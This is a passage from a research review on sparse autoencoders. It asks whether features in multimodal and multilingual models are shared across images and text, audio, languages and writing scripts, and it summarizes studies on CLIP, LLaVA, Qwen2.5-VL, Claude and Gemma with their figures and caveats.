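For SigLIP2 and AIMv2, the features active on both images and text can distinguish CIFAR-10's ten broad classes, such as cats, ships and airplanes, almost as well as the original vectors can. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes including many dog breeds, accuracy falls by a third or more in every model. Some of that loss would occur even if the dictionaries didn't separate images from text, because 32 active features preserve less detail than a full vector. Still, the results show that images and text share some information, and suggest that this information is coarse.

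### Music and its captions

The pattern extends beyond images. *Mind the Gap* observed a modality gap in models for several kinds of data, and *COMET* (2026) examines the gap between audio and text. Kaushik and colleagues trained what they believe are the first SAEs on a joint audio-text space. They used a version of CLAP adapted to music, with 30-second clips and their captions as training data.

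Many features in the standard SAE were never active on both music and text. As with CLIP, this made it harder to match inputs across media. Accuracy at identifying a clip's genre fell from 71.0 per cent with the original CLAP vectors to 37.6 per cent with the SAE's features. For musical instruments, it fell from 33.9 to 26.5 per cent. In searches for the clip that fits a caption, the average of 1/rank for the right clip fell from 0.075 to 0.023, where 1 would mean the right clip always came first.

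Genre accuracy drops about as much as CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, although genre is a far coarser distinction. This result comes from a single audio model in a single study, but the model's encoders and data have little in common with those of the image models. All of these models do use contrastive training with separate encoders, which leaves a gap between modalities in the SAE's input.

### Language models that take images

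LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images, works differently. It cuts a picture into patches, turns them into vectors with CLIP's image encoder, and passes these through a small network called a projector. The resulting image tokens enter the language model alongside the text tokens, where the same layers process both and text tokens can take in information from the image. An SAE trained on such a model reconstructs one token at a time, so a feature can be active on a patch that shows an elephant, on the word "elephant", or on both.

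In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, using a balanced mix of image and text tokens from 1.2 million captioned images. They found image and text representations "quite disjoint", though increasingly shared in deeper layers.

Their experiments on the model's behaviour also pointed to separate representations. They took the difference between the average activations for two ImageNet classes and added this vector to the image tokens of a picture. When they computed the vector from images, the model's description changed. For example, steering towards "pizza" made it describe a farm with hay bales as a picnic. A vector computed from the class names worked no better than a random one. Erasing the image tokens after layer 12 barely affected how coherent the descriptions were, probably because the text tokens already held the information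 the model needed. Some of the sharing in deeper layers may therefore occur on image tokens that no longer influence the answer much.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) give the most detailed counts, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 active features per token at four layers. For each feature, they collected the image regions and caption words that activated it most strongly. One model described the image regions, and a second summarized the themes of the regions and the words and judged whether the two agreed. The results below are for the standard SAE, as percentages of the features with a recognizable theme. The last row is their percentage of features with both an image theme and a text theme, multiplied by the share of those features whose themes agreed.

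| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 17.8 | 18.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Text only | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Both | 77.2 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Both, with themes that agree | 22.7 | 25.2 | 21.9 | 20.2 |

Judged only by activity, between two thirds and three quarters of the features are shared between images and text. But only about 30 per cent of these had the same theme in both, even though any agreement score above zero counted as a match. So between a fifth and a quarter of all features carry one concept across both media. The rest of the apparently shared features resemble the hypothetical one that is active for photographs of elephants and sentences about tax law. Liao and colleagues show a real example from a modified SAE they propose. The image regions that activate this feature most strongly show pugs, and the texts that activate it most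 strongly contain the word "umpire".

A feature can combine one meaning in images with a different one in text because the loss favours merging directions that are close together, whatever they mean. Each token is either an image patch or a piece of text, so the feature never has to represent both meanings at once.

The true share of matching features could be higher, because the procedure depends on what the describing model can recognize. One feature had the text theme "Big Ben" and the image theme "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". A judge has to know what Big Ben looks like to see that the two agree. When Liao and colleagues asked a model to summarize the image regions directly, without first describing each one, it found nothing the regions had in common.

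They also used SigLIP2 to measure monosemanticity, meaning how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another. At layer 15, the standard SAE's features that were active on both media averaged 0.492 on images and 0.869 on text. Liao and colleagues conclude that concepts are harder for SAEs to isolate in images, where a feature for park benches may also be active on the surrounding grass. The size of the difference is hard to judge because SigLIP2 places images and text in different cones of its embedding space, and two random image regions may be less similar there than two random pieces of text. Sharing features between media doesn't appear to explain the low image score, since image-only features at the same layer averaged 0.479.

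A difference in sparsity could explain the contrast between LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL. Rajaram and colleagues' SAEs had about 5 active features per token, so using one to mark the token as image or text would have taken up about a fifth of them. With the other study's 256 active features, it would take up less than 1%. But the two studies also differ in model, data and method of counting, and neither varied the number of active features to test this explanation.

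*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also found overlap in the older LLaVA 1.5. For most of the ImageNet classes it examined, some features were among the top 1 per cent both for pictures of the class and for text about it. The comparison is exploratory and has no baseline showing the overlap for mismatched classes, so some of the overlap could come from features that are active on most inputs.

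### What changes with depth

Research on multimodal fine-tuning, which teaches a trained language model to use images, gives a clue to why early layers share less. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) started with existing SAEs trained on the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B. They continued training them on LLaVA-MORE, which adds image input to that model, and compared each feature's direction before and after. The directions stayed nearly the same in every layer when the SAEs were trained only on text tokens. When the training data included image tokens, with or without text, the directions changed a lot in the early layers and much less in later ones.

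Text directions evidently fit image tokens poorly when the tokens have just left the projector, and better after several layers of processing. Consistent with this, the text-only SAEs left 0.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, averaged over layers, while the image-only SAEs left 3.7 per cent. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used nearly the same procedure and also found large early changes in SAEs trained on image tokens, which it attributes to the projector.

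Fine-tuning adapted relatively few of the existing text features to images. Nearly half of the features in Naghashyar and colleagues' text-only SAEs had no energy on visual input. About 5 per cent had energy on visual input and were also among the quarter whose directions had changed most. That figure depends on the cut-off they chose, but some of the adapted features clearly affect the model's answers. Removing the direction of one such feature from the text tokens at layer 7 lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on questions about whether one object is above another, but by only 0.1 points on general questions about images.

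Sharing doesn't always increase with depth. In the Qwen2.5-VL counts, the share of features active on both media falls slightly from layer 5 to layer 20. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a much steeper fall in a 24-layer model that reads text and produces speech tokens. Features active on both text and speech made up 42.6 per cent of the dictionary at the input, 47.3 per cent at layer 12 and 4.1 per cent at layer 20, where 74.3 per cent of features were active mainly on speech. At the final layer the balance reversed, with 83.1 per cent of features for text and 2.6 per cent for both.

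The type of output the model produces may explain the fall up to layer 20. A speech model has to work out the acoustic details of the next sound in its late layers, and text features help little with that. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL produce text, so their late layers have no comparable reason to specialize in images. Middle layers may therefore be the best place to look for shared features, but the evidence comes from a handful of models and from counts that mostly don't measure whether the meaning is the same.

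### The Claude 3 Sonnet features

The best-known examples of features for both images and text came from such a layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. All of the training data was text.

Some features were nevertheless active on relevant images. The most famous one was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others covered neuroscience, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues wrote that many features were multimodal in this sense, and Anthropic told the public that its features responded to images of an entity as well as to its name. This seems to contradict the later CLIP results, in which most features belonged to one medium.

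Much of the difference arises because Templeton and colleagues give examples of multimodal features, while Kaushik and colleagues count them. Templeton and colleagues chose the four features they examined most closely because they were easy to interpret, and cautioned that these did not represent the whole dictionary. About 65 per cent of the features in their largest dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million active features. If only 1 per cent of those were shared between images and text, there would still be more than 100,000 examples to choose from. Templeton and colleagues also treat a feature as multimodal if it is active on some relevant images, which is closer to Kaushik and colleagues' "both" category than to a modality score near 0.5.

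The dictionary was trained only on text, so it could not learn a separate feature for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When a picture arrives, the encoder can only activate features it learned from text or leave part of the activation unexplained. The bridge feature was active on the right pictures, which is good evidence that pictures and mentions of the bridge had something in common in the model at that layer. We can't infer much from this about what an SAE would do if a second bridge feature for images could lower its loss. We can't determine that from Papadimitriou and colleagues' mixtures either, since even the most text-heavy one contained one image for every five texts.

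SAEs trained on CLIP also work on a different kind of activation. CLIP's image and text encoders have separate weights and share a space only in their final vectors, where the modality gap is. In models like LLaVA, images and text pass through the same layers, and image tokens fit text directions better as they move through them. Anthropic did not disclose enough about Claude 3 Sonnet to establish how closely it resembles models like LLaVA.

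Rajaram and colleagues' study of LLaVA-NeXT is the closest to a direct comparison. They used the architecture and training procedure of the Claude SAEs with no major changes, but trained on images and text together, and their features for the two media were largely separate. This suggests that adding images to the training data is enough to bring the split back, even in a generative model. But their SAEs also had only about 5 active features per token, while the Claude SAEs had up to 300. Text-derived vectors also failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, so the model's representations of images and text may have had less in common for any dictionary to find.

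## Which features do languages share, and which are tied to one language?

Language models process different languages more uniformly than images and text, because every language arrives as tokens and passes through the same layers from the start. Dictionaries for these models contain some features that work in more than a dozen languages and others that are active almost only in one. Most of the one-language features described so far seem to represent the language itself, so they are not evidence of a source split. There is less evidence on whether ordinary concepts split by language, and much of it consists of overlap counts.

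### Grammar in 23 languages

The most detailed evidence for sharing concerns grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90 per cent English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages. They used sentences in those 23 languages, labelled for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. For each combination of property and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's middle-layer activations.

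They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each probe by multiplying a change in the feature's strength by the slope of the probe's output with respect to that feature. This is much faster than removing thousands of features one by one. For each probe, they kept the 32 most influential features. Lists for the same property in different languages had a Jaccard overlap of up to 50 per cent, or about 21 shared features out of 32. One feature was on the lists of all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

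To test whether the probes relied on the shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues set groups of features to zero and remeasured the probes' performance. One group contained features on a single language's list, and another contained features on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama 3, removing the entire second group lowered the probes' average performance to 61 per cent, which is close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of that group lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small set of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. However, the ranking used to select that quarter also considered the strength of each feature's effect, so these features were the most influential as well as the most widely shared.

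Little of the result comes from features that appear on many lists because they matter to every probe, whatever the property. The multilingual features for two different grammatical values, such as "past" and "plural", overlapped by only 13.9 per cent on average. "Masculine" and "singular" overlapped by 40.6 per cent, but many languages mark both with the same word ending.

The shared features also affected what Llama 3 wrote. Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed one feature at a multiple of its highest normal strength. This often turned present tense into past or singular into plural, and rarely changed other grammatical properties. But some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the translations, and extreme strengths sometimes produced nonsense.

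The results show that one feature can represent the plural in several languages. But number and tense appear in almost every sentence, so a general feature for them is useful to a dictionary. Rarer concepts, such as elephants, may not have features shared across languages.

### Features that mark a language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features tied to one language. They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave each feature a monolinguality score for each language:

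ν = μ − γ

Here μ is the feature's average strength in the language, and γ is the average of its mean strengths in the other nine languages. For most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest.

Like energy, this score favours features that are active on nearly every token. A feature that has a strength of 10 on 80 per cent of French tokens and is never active in other languages scores 8. A feature for elephants in French sentences, with a strength of 20 on one French token in a thousand, is just as exclusive to French but scores only 0.02. The top of the ranking therefore consists of features for the language itself, and features for concepts split by language would be far down the list.

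Deng and colleagues also tested whether these features respond only to words in their own language. They had GPT-4o write sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. At the end of a Spanish sentence, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more than they did alone, though less than Spanish nouns did. They also activated their own language's feature less than they did alone. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and both were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The features evidently represent the language of the passage as well as the language of the word.

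When Deng and colleagues removed the directions of a language's two highest-scoring features from the activations, the model's predictions became much worse in that language and hardly changed in most others. But in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so removing it affected both languages.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how often a feature is active instead of how strongly. Their method, SAE-LAPE, computes the share of tokens on which a feature is active in each language, written p₁ to p₁₅ for 15 languages. It divides these shares by their sum to get q₁ to q₁₅, and computes their entropy:

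H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₁₅ ln q₁₅)

H is 0 for a feature that is active in only one language and ln 15, or about 2.7, for one that is equally common in all 15. Andrylie and colleagues also required a feature to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of texts in some language. The feature's rate in every other language had to be less than half its highest rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features met these conditions.

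Most of the 540 were in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly. Those shared by nine or more were mostly in early and middle layers. This fits a common account of multilingual models in which early layers turn words into shared meanings and late layers turn those meanings back into the words of one language.

Andrylie and colleagues identified a text's language by counting how often each language's features were active and choosing the language with the highest count. On 15 languages, this method was only slightly less accurate than fastText, a widely used language-identification tool. Strengthening a language's features in several layers at once could also make the model write in that language, though stronger settings produced more incoherent text.

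English fits the pattern less well. Andrylie and colleagues found that changing English features had different effects from changing the features of other languages. They suspect that English features are narrower and active less often, because English dominates the training data of both the model and the dictionary.

### A concept or a language?

Some labels in Andrylie and colleagues' study name concepts. Two Korean features had labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, a Thai feature was labelled "Thailand", and a Hindi feature "Pakistan". These labels probably describe only the strongest examples of features that also respond to ordinary Korean, Thai or Hindi, not concepts that the dictionary represents separately for one language. Each feature had to be active in at least 98 per cent of the texts in its language, and most Thai texts don't mention Thailand. The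 strongest examples can even come from the wrong language. For example, one feature that the method classified as Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

Two features in layer 15 more plausibly combine a language with a type of text. Both are specific to English, but one responds to conversation and storytelling, and the other to formal or factual writing.

*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* (2025), a workshop study of Gemma 2 2B, sorted features by language in English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Shared features dominated the early layers, while the middle layers had both shared and language-specific ones. All five languages, not just English, had features of their own. This sorting doesn't show whether an Arabic feature represents Arabic itself or some concept in Arabic. The study also found that Arabic text activated few features and that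 the tokenizer broke Arabic words into many pieces. When a feature is missing on an Arabic token, the reason may therefore be that the model hasn't yet combined the pieces into a word, rather than that the concept has a separate Arabic feature.

*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a concept can have different features in different languages. It ranked features by how much more they responded to slang than to literal usage, and compared the top 100 for English, Hebrew and Russian. Layer 9 had 250 different features on the three lists:

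| Languages whose top 100 include the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly two | 32 | 30 |
| Only one | 209 | 210 |

Nine or ten shared features are far more than chance would produce, but more than four fifths of the features appear on only one list. Informality therefore seems to have a small shared core and many features that differ by language. The split is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because slang terms in different languages also differ in meaning. That difference alone might keep a feature that responds to an English slang word for money from responding to Hebrew slang for a party.

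### Do shared features do the same work?

A feature can be active in two languages without playing the same role in both. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this by swapping feature strengths between languages. They had five small language models solve grade-school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 active features per token on activations from the solutions.

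They aligned two solutions to the same problem by counting tokens back from the end of the reasoning. At each position they tested, they found the features that were active in both languages and replaced their strengths in one solution with those from the other. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE could not reconstruct. If shared features have the same function in both languages, this swap should barely change the token that the model predicts at the end of its reasoning. The table gives the range of results across the layers they tested in each model.

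| Model | Active features shared by two languages | Swaps that changed the most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

Languages shared the most features in Gemma, and swapping features there caused the most disruption, partly because each swap changed more than 110 features in Gemma and only about seven in Llama. Bogdanov and Huang therefore also divided the change in the model's predicted probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, by the number of features swapped. By this measure, individual features were no more interchangeable in layers with high overlap. The average change per feature was 0.0138 in layers where languages shared more than 60 per cent of features, nearly all of which were in Gemma, compared with 0.0080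 in layers with 15 to 60 per cent sharing and 0.0124 in layers with less.

These figures lack an upper reference point because the same-language control copied feature strengths from a solution into itself, which changes nothing. Two independent English solutions to the same problem would differ in wording and step order, and swapping features between them might also disrupt predictions. The changed predictions therefore can't all be attributed to language.

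In a more informative control, strengths from a different problem usually caused more disruption than strengths from the same problem in another language, so the shared features generally carried some information about the problem. In Gemma's standard dictionary, though, strengths from a different problem were slightly less disruptive at the layer tested, so its overlap of about 90 per cent seems to have little to do with the problem's content.

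Gemma's overlap may also depend on how Bogdanov and Huang encoded the activations. They trained the SAEs on activations rescaled to a standard range, but used the original scale for the main swaps. When they repeated some swaps with rescaled activations, the number of shared features changed, and the one Gemma layer they tried produced no valid swaps. On the original scale, a few very large coordinates could activate the same features regardless of the text. The 87 to 96 per cent overlap is therefore weak evidence that Gemma shares meanings across languages.

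Even the features most consistently shared across languages may not represent mathematics. In four models, Bogdanov and Huang found that these features marked the full stop after an answer, the verb that introduces the answer ("is" in English, "ist" in German) or the start of a reasoning step.

They also trained a second set of SAEs with an extra loss term that rewards similar features for the same problem in any language. These SAEs represented the languages more similarly at almost every layer, but lowered the disruption per feature at only 39 of 78 layers, including all 25 tested in the two Qwen models and none of Gemma's 16. At layer 17 of Llama, sharing rose from 6 to 9 per cent, while the proportion of swaps that changed the prediction rose from 11 to 26 per cent.

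### One translation switch among 22 candidates

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested features individually instead of changing them together. They looked for features that start a translation, using four combinations of instruction, source and target language, one of which contained no English. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 features met their criteria in all four settings and, coincidentally, 22 also did in Gemma 3 4B.

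They then doubled each feature's strength at the end of the prompt, or removed the feature by setting it to zero, and scored the translations. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed. Only one feature in each model clearly did this in all four settings. Doubling the one in Gemma 2 raised the score by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 language combinations that Nguyen and colleagues tested, where the unmodified model scored between 52 and 69. Removing it lowered the score every time. In English-to-Chinese translation, removing it also raised the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese from 36 to 53 per cent. The model often summarized the text or gave advice about it instead of translating it.

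Nguyen and colleagues conclude that features found in several languages have the same effect in them far less often than their presence suggests. Not all of the other 21 features in each model were irrelevant. Removing one of them in Gemma 3 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in all four settings, but doubling it also did harm, so it is important for translation in every setting but is not a switch. Nguyen and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, so some of the weaker ones may matter in combination.

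The successful features show that sharing can go beyond overlap. Gemma 2's feature works with instructions in six languages, even though its dictionary was trained mainly on English text.

### Where a model chooses its output language

A feature that differs between English and French may depend on the language the model is about to write rather than the one it has just read. Qian and Scherrer separated content from output language by copying activations between translation prompts. They chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as into English but not into Chinese. They copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they did the same with a successful prompt for an unrelated sentence.

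The effects appeared in three stages:

| Effect of the copied activation | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the output to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Supplies content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Distinguishes closely related target languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

At layer 16 of Gemma, an activation from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English as well as one from the matching sentence did, so the switch did not depend on content. At layer 17, it mattered which sentence the activation came from. The effect was clearest on four-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another. Copying the activation from the correct run into the incorrect one gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. Activations from other questions left accuracy near chance.

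The choice between two languages other than English came later and was harder to change. Copying activations switched at most 44 per cent of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, and at most 12 per cent between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. A dictionary trained on late layers will therefore contain features for the words the model is about to output, and these will differ between languages even if the model represents the content the same way.

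Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce the switch to English by changing SAE features. Copying or adding full activations put 76 to 97 per cent of outputs into English, but when they changed selected features instead, at most 5 per cent were in English. The directions of the 50 most relevant features accounted for only 48 per cent of the difference between successful and failing prompts at layer 15, compared with 80 per cent at layer 13. For closely related languages, 50 features accounted for more than 90 per cent of the difference, but changing the selected features still did not change the output language.

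This seems to conflict with Andrylie and colleagues' success in steering a model's language, but they changed features in several layers and at every token, whereas Qian and Scherrer changed one token at one layer. Language features can therefore influence the output without being the main signal at any one token and layer.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose features. Brinkmann and colleagues started with features that influence a grammatical concept and checked how many languages each feature does this in. Deng and colleagues started with features that are much stronger in one language than in others. The same dictionary could produce both results, because it can contain both a feature for the plural and a feature for French. Neither study estimates what proportion of all concepts is split.

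The dictionary's training data matters too. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so it had little Turkish text from which to learn a separate plural feature. Similarly, Anthropic's text-only dictionary could not learn a separate feature for pictures of a bridge. Bogdanov and Huang trained on solutions in all six languages and found little sharing in Llama 3.2 3B. But they also used a smaller model and counted every active feature, not just those for grammar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Features for a language itself appear with either kind of training data. Andrylie and colleagues found them in similar layers with a multilingual dictionary for Llama and mostly English dictionaries for Gemma 2.

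The amount of sharing also varies by layer. Andrylie and colleagues found the most widely shared features in early and middle layers, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that toxicity features overlapped most in the middle layers. In the Qwen models that Bogdanov and Huang studied, however, sharing generally rose towards the final layers. They measured features in the last part of a solution, where the next tokens are often numbers or punctuation that look the same in every language. Late layers could share features there because they are preparing the same output.

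In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same core features for smallness and opposites were active each time, and they led to a concept of largeness that the model then expressed in the language of the question. Larger models may share more features between languages. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features that a smaller model did. But size can't explain all of the variation. Qwen3 1.7B and 4B had similar levels of sharing, while Gemma, Llama and Phi models of 3 to 4 billion parameters differed widely.

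Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the feature overlap between English texts and their French translations increased with text length. Because this might have happened only because longer texts accumulate irrelevant active features, they also compared the first and last sentences of paired paragraphs, which were about equally long on average. Last sentences usually overlapped more than first sentences when the paragraphs were translations of each other, and less when they were unrelated. This preliminary result suggests that the model builds up a more specific shared representation as it processes more text, so a test that uses only short, isolated sentences may underestimate how much two languages share.

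## Does changing only the script change the features?

Translating a sentence changes its vocabulary and grammar, and often its script, so a low feature overlap between two languages is hard to attribute to any one of these. Serbian makes it possible to change only the script, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts Cyrillic text into Latin without losing anything. "Слон пије воду" and "Slon pije vodu" are the same three words, meaning "the elephant drinks water". A language model receives different tokens for them because even letters that look alike, such as the "o" in both sentences, have different character codes.

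Linguists call the use of several writing systems for one language digraphia. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) gives Malay and Punjabi as other examples. Both would be less clean tests, because one of each language's two scripts derives from Arabic and often omits vowels.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and Cyrillic Serbian, and made a Latin-letter copy of each Serbian sentence. Every version also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne compared the features active at the last token, using Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap across all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The last column converts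 this overlap into a number of shared features, assuming 22 active features per sentence.

| What changes | Sentences compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
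| Everything, including meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script replaces only three or four of the 22 features, fewer than any other change in the table. The ordering stayed the same when Karne used SAEs with more active features or a dictionary 16 times as wide, and also in two smaller Gemma models.

The overlap between the two Serbian versions stayed high through most of the network and fell sharply near the output. The overlap between Serbian and Russian was also high in early layers but declined throughout the second half of the network. For English sentences and Russian paraphrases, overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

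Judging by feature labels, which are only a rough guide, the sharing of content peaks in the middle of the network, later than total overlap does. At layer 16, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had about 16 active features in common, but fewer than four of those had labels that described content. Most of the other labels described surface form, such as formatting or particular tokens. The number of shared features with content labels rose to about seven at layers 31 and 40, then fell to between four and five at layer 53.

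Karne did not publish the same breakdown for the two Serbian scripts, so the 0.73 may also include many features that have little to do with content. Even content features fail to activate on Cyrillic sentences somewhat more often than on Latin ones in deeper layers.

### Script matters more in small models

One weakness of the comparison between script and wording is that the script pair is Serbian and the wording pair is English. Karne's earlier study, *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested both changes in Serbian. It used only 30 sentences but covered five sizes of Gemma 3, with dictionaries of 65,536 features. The middle column below averages the two scripts.

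| Model | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentence, other script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, changing the script altered more features than rewording the sentence did. A sentence's features overlapped only slightly more with those of the same sentence in the other script than with those of an unrelated sentence. The two changes had about the same effect at 1 billion parameters, and changing the script had less effect than rewording from 4 billion upwards. In the largest model, changing both script and wording gave a feature overlap of 0.47, only about 0.03 less than changing the wording alone.

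Results for another model family are less clear. In Llama 3.1 8B, Karne found an average overlap of 0.48 between the two Serbian scripts, still the highest of the four comparisons. But the overlap for paraphrases stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 at every layer, so its average was at most 0.08 lower.

### Romanized Hindi, Russian and Chinese

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used software to romanize FLORES+ sentences (rewrite them in Latin letters) for nine languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese. For languages where diacritics, such as the bar in "ā", made a difference, they produced versions with and without them.

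Verma and colleagues compared only language features, not all active features. They selected these with Andrylie and colleagues' SAE-LAPE method and the same cut-offs of 98 per cent of texts and 10 per cent of tokens. They made separate lists for the native and romanized texts and measured the overlap between the lists. They did the same for individual neurons, the model's own units, with a similar selection method.

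In Llama 3.2 1B, the native and romanized lists typically overlapped by less than 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Verma and colleagues put the average overlap at about 0.11 for this model and about 0.25 for Llama 3 8B. The romanized lists shared almost nothing with the English one, so the models were not simply treating Latin letters as English. Even removing the diacritics changed most of a list, but shuffling the words in each sentence left an overlap of about 0.60.

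A model that cannot read romanized text would also produce a low overlap. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English and scored the results by their similarity to reference translations:

| Source language | Llama 3.2 1B, native | Llama 3.2 1B, romanized | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
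| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the models understand romanized text but process it separately. This is plausible for Russian in the larger model, but not for Japanese in either model or for Hindi in the smaller one. Romanization can also remove information. Many Chinese words share a romanized spelling with other words, especially without tone marks, so romanizing Chinese preserves meaning less well than switching scripts does in Serbian.

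Verma and colleagues also tested how the listed neurons affect the model's output. In Llama 3.2 1B, they took the neurons on the native Hindi list but not the romanized one, and replaced their activity on Hindi text with their average activity on English text. The model often switched to English. In Llama 3 8B, the same replacement raised perplexity on Hindi, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, almost eightfold. Replacing the activity of neurons that appear on both lists changed perplexity by only about 5 per cent in either model. The neurons tied to native script therefore seem to help determine what the model writes. This experiment did not cover SAE features.

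### How a model chooses which script to write

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied this choice without SAEs, in Llama and Aya models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They started with 900 sentences each in Hindi and Arabic, in both native script and the romanized forms people use in everyday writing. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a classifier to tell the scripts apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier did little better than chance in early layers and was almost perfect in later ones. In the Aya models it was accurate at most layers, but by two other measures, the activations for the two scripts still moved apart in later layers.

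Gurgurov and colleagues subtracted one script's average activations from the other's to get a direction at each layer. Adding these directions as the model wrote an answer could switch the answer's script and largely preserve its meaning. For example, the model answered a question about time management, written in Hindi script, with Hindi in Latin letters. Directions computed only from Hindi and Arabic also switched Greek, Thai and Cyrillic output to Latin letters in most cases. The reverse directions did not lead to a single script. Polish output sometimes drifted towards Cyrillic, and Indonesian towards Thai script.

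Gurgurov and colleagues then looked for the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, that control the output script. They copied the output of selected heads from a run on Hindi in its native script into a run on romanized Hindi. Copying five heads from late layers of Llama 3.1 8B at every step switched all outputs to the native script, but copying only the top three switched none. Copying the same five heads from the romanized run into the native-script run switched 77 per cent of outputs to Latin script. Turning off the top ten heads switched 20 per cent of native-script outputs to Latin and no Latin outputs to the native script. They infer that a small mechanism produces non-Latin scripts and that Latin is closer to a default.

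These results suggest that much of the difference between scripts is the same across concepts and even across languages, so a compact dictionary could use the same content features for both scripts. The late separation also fits Karne's finding that overlap drops near the output, where the model computes the next token in one script or the other.

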